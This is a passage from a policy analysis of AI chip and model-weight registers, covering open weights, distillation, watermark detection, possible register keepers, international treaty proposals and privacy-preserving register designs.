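### Openly published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a list of authorised holders has no purpose, because everyone is authorised to hold them. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed for this, and its data-centre guidelines stated that nothing in them should prevent anyone from deliberately publishing weights.

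There are also far too many holders of model weights to register. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads, Mondaq reports, and developers use them as the base for about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. People can run the downloaded files anywhere, and no company can cut them off. Even a complete record of downloads would be of little use, since anyone who downloads a file can pass it on.

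Publishing a model's weights can't be undone. If officials later discovered that a published model could help people make weapons, they could ask platforms to remove it, but everyone who had downloaded it would still have it. A register could therefore affect the outcome only before publication, for instance if developers had to report plans to publish a model above a certain size and share the results of safety tests.

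A more modest use of fingerprints could be to help a register record which models descend from which. Tests like Zhu and colleagues' can show that a supposedly new model is a modified Qwen. If someone found a dangerous flaw in the original, officials would then know which other models to check.

How much this limits a register of closed weights depends on how far published models lag behind. In May 2026, American government evaluators judged one published Chinese model to be about eight months behind the best models. In July, they found another comparable to an American model released about six months before it. If that gap lasts, someone who steals a leading closed model gets perhaps half a year ahead of someone who waits for a free one. That could matter a great deal to a military or a rival laboratory. But even if a register protected a closed model perfectly for five years, free models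 would have the same abilities for most of that time.

### Models trained on another model's outputs

A competitor can also copy many of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The competitor asks the model many questions and trains a different model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek openly describes using its R1 model to help produce about 800,000 worked examples, then training six smaller models on them. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming. They were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so a test of their weights would link them to those models and not to R1.

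Limits on outgoing data would hardly slow this down. If each example took 20 kilobytes, all 800,000 would take 16 gigabytes, compared with nearly 700 gigabytes for R1's weights. Even at 1 megabit per second, the examples could be sent out of the data centre in a day and a half. They would also look like the answers a model is supposed to send out.

Classification 4E091 would probably have missed most small models trained on a large model's answers. BIS counted the operations used to train a model but not the work of collecting its training data, so a small model could stay far below the threshold of 10^26 operations however much computing power had gone into the large one.

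Developers can sometimes detect distillation afterwards if they have watermarked their model's answers from the start by putting a hidden statistical pattern in the words. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained a new model on text watermarked this way. With access to that model's weights, they could detect the pattern even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked, a result with less than a 1 in 100,000 probability of arising by chance. A competitor may be able to weaken the pattern by rewriting the answers before training on them.

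A registry office would also have to decide how to classify a model trained on another model's outputs. Calling it an unauthorised copy would stretch the term, because it contains none of the original's weights and many developers train on other models' outputs with permission. The clearest approach would be to register it as a new model and require its developer to name any model whose outputs made up a large part of the training data. The office would again be relying on self-reporting, and a developer who had broken a competitor's terms of service would be unlikely to report honestly.

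The company whose model answered the questions has better evidence, because it has customer records. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. To notice the pattern, the company has to link thousands of ordinary-looking accounts to the same customer, much as chip officials have to link several shell companies to the same owner.

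## Who should keep the register, and who may read it?

Anthropic could link thousands of accounts to three companies because it had the customer records, and it could decide whether to tell anyone. The keeper of a chip register would have similar power. It would know how many chips each owner has, and it could ignore an entry that embarrassed it or pass other entries to an intelligence service.

### Four possible keepers

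| Keeper | What it can see | Whom it can compel | Why it might hide or misuse entries | Who would probably refuse to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its own chips, their keys and their first buyers | Customers who want more chips | Finding diversion can cost it sales or a fine | Rival makers, and buyers who distrust its government |
| National authority | Whatever its laws make companies report | Companies at home, and foreign ones that need its licences | It could use the data for spying or in trade talks | Rival governments and some allies |
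| International body | What governments declare and inspectors find | Nobody directly | Powerful members could block inquiries | Governments outside the treaty, and military sites |
| Shared ledger | Every entry participants make | Nobody | Participants could study competitors' entries | Companies that want to keep their holdings secret |

A manufacturer could start keeping the register soonest. Nvidia already runs Fleet Intelligence and holds the records needed to recognise its own chips. On 30 November 2026, it promised to check customers' sites after delivery and said a new chief compliance officer would report to Jensen Huang and the board, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

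The problem with having the manufacturer keep the register is its motives. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in early October that the diversion authorities and the media had found was insignificant compared with the capacity China already had. By then prosecutors had brought the $2.5 billion Super Micro case. A register keeper with this view has little reason to look for more missing chips.

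A manufacturer also sees only its own products. A company with 5,000 Nvidia chips and 5,000 AMD chips would appear in two registers, and AMD is unlikely to give Nvidia its customer list.

A national authority can cover every maker and punish a false entry, and the American one may soon be able to demand more information. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, points out that the House version of the Chip Security Act would require some companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips to give the Commerce Department information on request, even if they need no export licence. The July 2025 draft applied only to people with a licence or other authorisation. The change could let officials record sales to close allies, about which they know little today.

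If one country keeps the register, its government decides which other governments may read it. Malaysia's trade minister had to ask Washington who was buying chips in Malaysia. It would be fairer if each country kept its own register and the two governments compared entries whenever chips crossed a border between them, but this would work only if both wanted to catch smugglers.

In a shared ledger, every participant has a copy. The buyer and seller both sign each transfer, and each new batch of entries includes a hash of the previous batch. If someone alters an old entry, the hashes no longer match and the other participants notice. This would stop a keeper from quietly deleting a record, but a buyer and seller could still sign a false one together. The ledger would also still need a keeper to decide who may join, replace lost keys and correct honest mistakes.

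For export enforcement, a national authority looks like the best keeper of the register. Manufacturers would supply the chips' public keys, and independent auditors would compare the entries with factory output. This arrangement would not work for a treaty between rivals, because neither the United States nor China would trust a register that the other could edit.

### Three international proposals

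In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose a registry run by a central regulator and checked by inspectors. They assume that there is worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that some governments might spend billions of dollars on cheating. The checks should therefore make cheating much harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

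*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, whose subtitle is "Building the Pause Button", starts from less agreement. It explicitly does not assume that the political will exists, and sets out what governments would need if they wanted to pause the largest training runs. It has two registers:

- **A supply registry**, in which chipmakers and factories report how many chips they make, the chips' specifications and their sales.
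- **A chain-of-custody registry**, in which each powerful chip gets a cryptographic identifier at the factory, followed by entries for its owners, transfers, locations and declared uses.

Comparing the two would reveal missing chips, which would appear in the first but not the second. The proposal also suggests recording chips' serial numbers on a blockchain, a type of shared ledger, to make the records harder to alter.

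A new international body would set standards, run the registry and warn governments about suspicious entries. The proposal models it on the IAEA or Intelsat. Intelsat is an odd choice because it began as a group of governments that jointly ran communications satellites. The new body might have no legal authority over governments. National customs officers would seize undeclared chips, and suppliers would deny offenders firmware updates, design software or chipmaking machines.

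This arrangement needs fewer countries to sign than a world treaty would. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could run much of it, because their companies control most of the supplies. But it would put the least pressure on buyers who can use Chinese chips, and governments with few inspectors would need outside funding to take part.

#### The treaty draft

Aaron Scher also helped to write the most detailed version, a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition's technical body would keep a register of every group of connected or co-located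 chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the threshold. That many chips would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the most the treaty would allow for training a model. But because the threshold is set in computing power, it takes fewer newer chips to reach it. Five B300s would exceed it, according to BIS's performance scores.

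Governments would have 120 days to find all these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit the register. Each entry would give the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice of any transfer, and the technical body would have to approve the transfer. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so an owner could not hide the smuggling of a chip by reporting it as burnt out.

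Governments might not be able to apply these strict rules to small sites. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The threshold is therefore well below the size that governments could reliably detect. The draft also requires only reasonable efforts to monitor sales of loose chips.

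The treaty's requirement to find old chips seems right. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that newer methods let developers combine different kinds of hardware in one training run. A developer could therefore add old, unregistered chips to registered ones and exceed a limit without officials noticing.

The United States and China would have far more access than anyone else. The technical body would have to protect trade and state secrets but also give both governments everything it received, unfiltered, so both would receive a French or Indian company's entries. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, would probably take part through a side agreement, as it does with nuclear inspections.

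The United States and China could also each veto the inspection of a suspected site on their own territory, because an inspection would need the agreement of the whole executive council, and they would at first be its only members. The other country would still have satellites, spies, informants and routine monitoring of declared sites, but the veto is a serious weakness in a treaty meant for two countries that distrust each other.

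Of the three proposals, the treaty draft requires the most agreement, because both governments would have to halt work they consider vital. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will does not exist and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as limited declarations of chips and confidential yearly exchanges about data-centre locations and capacity.

### Trade secrets, spies and thieves

A company's chip count shows competitors roughly how large a model it can train. Cloud companies also have their customers' identities to protect. In Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), Yao Xu and Li Chenyao discuss a draft US rule that officials had just withdrawn. Yao and Li expected the rule to make buyers of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips disclose who rents their computing power. They argue that a company would be unlikely to get chips if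 it refused and might lose its customers' trust if it agreed.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that location checks reveal little. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that operators already track each chip's power use and temperature, which could show when they are training a model. It adds that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) argues that a chip can confirm its location without sending any other data.

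These are good answers about location checks, but a register also contains the names of owners and users. The July 2025 draft of the bill would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of locations and users, so some of the data might not stay with companies.

A central list might also attract attackers. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that a tracking system could broadcast sensitive locations. A register would add little to what spies can already see of the largest sites. Scher and colleagues say that satellites can see data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, including their electrical substations and waste heat. The danger is greater for small sites, since a stolen list could show thieves which ordinary office building contains a $450,000 server.

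CAIS Action Fund responds that location software would use security features chips already have and would add no new hardware weaknesses. This addresses the concern that someone could break into the chips, but not the concern that someone could steal the register.

### Backdoors and sovereignty

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could act as backdoors that give Americans access to secure systems, according to TRT World. Nvidia denies this and sums up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

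Some critics compare the Chip Security Act to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for police to read messages. The government abandoned it after a public outcry. CAIS Action Fund replies that location software could not read a chip's data or switch the chip off, and that the chip's owner would control the software. It also says the act forbids kill switches, but the July 2025 draft says only that nothing in the bill requires them.

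The fear of later, stronger controls is reasonable. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, one of the bill's House sponsors, plans to propose a stricter law next year. Companies would need licences to run advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. A foreign buyer could therefore accept today's location check and later find that the same chips needed American permission to work.

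To reassure Chinese officials, Nvidia could let independent experts examine the software and confirm that customers' chips run the same version. Reading the Fleet Intelligence source code would not be enough, because customers also have to trust the firmware inside the chips.

Besides backdoors, Yao and Li object that if American officials can inspect data centres and read their logs, countries will have digital infrastructure on their own soil that works like a US "enclave". They think this would affect allies too, and give the British company Nscale as an example. Better encryption would not answer this objection, because they are concerned with who is in charge. A register run by the host country would answer it better, but American officials would then depend on that country to report its own failures.

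### Lost sales and small owners

The American chip industry says mandatory tracking could hurt exports. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said in SIA (2026) that its members oppose diversion but could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushed requirements could damage global trust in American chips.

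The claim that tracking may be infeasible now looks weak. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could comply. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Companies could also comply through audits rather than tracking.

The argument about trust is harder to dismiss. Yao and Li expect American controls to split the world's AI industry into two camps, one centred on the United States and one that has to develop its own technology. Buyers who dislike the register could then buy from the second camp.

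Supporters think sellers would lose more sales without tracking than with it. CAIS Action Fund argues that if officials cannot tell where chips go, they have to choose between restricting exports to whole regions and tolerating smuggling. With tracking, they could allow more sales to trusted countries. The argument is persuasive only if officials relax other rules in return. In November 2026 they tightened the rules in Southeast Asia instead, requiring licences for most advanced chips before any register existed.

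Other supporters put security first. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said the bill would protect American industry and jobs and limit adversaries' access to computing power, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The advocacy group FDD Action argued in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would make existing export controls more effective. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan also called for exploring location checks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

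Honest companies would do most of the paperwork. Hoefer argues that they would spend time and money on tracking chips and reporting false alarms, while smugglers carried on through shell companies. He would rather have officials vet customers and watch resellers more closely. To do that, though, officials would need much the same information, including who bought the chips and who has them now.

Small owners would pay the most per chip. If registration takes 20 hours of staff time a year at $50 an hour, however many chips an owner has, it costs each owner $1,000 a year. That is $100 per chip for a laboratory with 10 chips and 10 cents per chip for a company with 10,000. Officials could reduce the burden by having sellers make the first entry. CBO expects companies covered by the American bill to have the requested information readily available, but this may be less true of a university that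 bought its chips second-hand.

### Registers that reveal less

A register can be useful even if its keeper cannot read most of it, but each of the following designs would make some violations harder to detect.

#### Sealed entries

Owners could submit entries as cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. For each chip:

1. The owner writes an entry with the serial number, owner and address, and adds a long random number.
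2. The owner calculates a hash of the two together and sends only the hash to the register.
3. During an inspection, officials pick some hashes at random, and the owner reveals the entries and random numbers behind them.
4. Officials recalculate the hashes to confirm that the owner has not changed the entries, then look for the chips.

The random number matters because serial numbers are easy to guess. Without it, officials who knew the rest of an entry could hash millions of possible serial numbers and see which one matched.

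Random inspections would work as well as before, but officials could no longer search the register. When a serial number turned up in a Shanghai loan filing, they would have to ask every owner to open its entries. Software also could not detect two companies registering the same chip. The keeper could still count each owner's entries, so the design would hide the details of a company's holdings but not their size.

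#### Countries instead of addresses

The register could record only the country each chip is in. Elizabeth Warren's proposed tag would show only that, and Dorsey says timing checks can already establish it without hardware changes. Scher and Thiergart also see it as an advantage that a chip could prove its general location without revealing its exact one.

If the register listed each chip's country but not its address, officials could not tell when chips were moved within a country. A smuggler could take 1,000 chips from a Malaysian data centre to a warehouse beside a port, and their entry would stay correct until they were shipped abroad. Officials also could not check whether a buyer's building had room for the chips it bought.

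Timing checks can also fail near borders. CAIS Action Fund puts their accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). Singapore is smaller than that and lies across a narrow strait from Malaysia, so a chip in one country could appear to be in the other.

A good compromise would be to show the country openly and seal the address. Inspectors could require the owner to reveal the address before a visit, and the owner could not substitute a different one. The request would give the owner some warning, so inspectors would have to arrive soon after making it.

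#### Separate keepers

Governments could also split the register. One keeper would list each chip's serial number, public key and location checks under a random code. A second keeper would hold a list matching each code to a company. A thief would need both lists to learn where a particular company's chips were. The first alone would reveal where chips were, and the second alone would reveal how many each company had. If a chip disappeared, the first keeper would send its code to the second and ask for the owner's name.

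Neither keeper could easily see patterns that involve both lists. Suppose the register covers a million chips and 0.45 percent fail each year, or about 87 a week. If a company with 40 chips secretly sold 20, the first keeper would see about 107 chips go silent that week, a total that could occur by chance about once a year. Only someone with both lists would notice that half of one company's chips had disappeared.

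The split would also slow investigations. Smugglers can move chips on within weeks, so a request that took a month to approve could come too late. Automatically approving requests about large groups of silent chips would help. The two keepers should be in different countries, because if both were American companies, the US government could order them to combine their lists.
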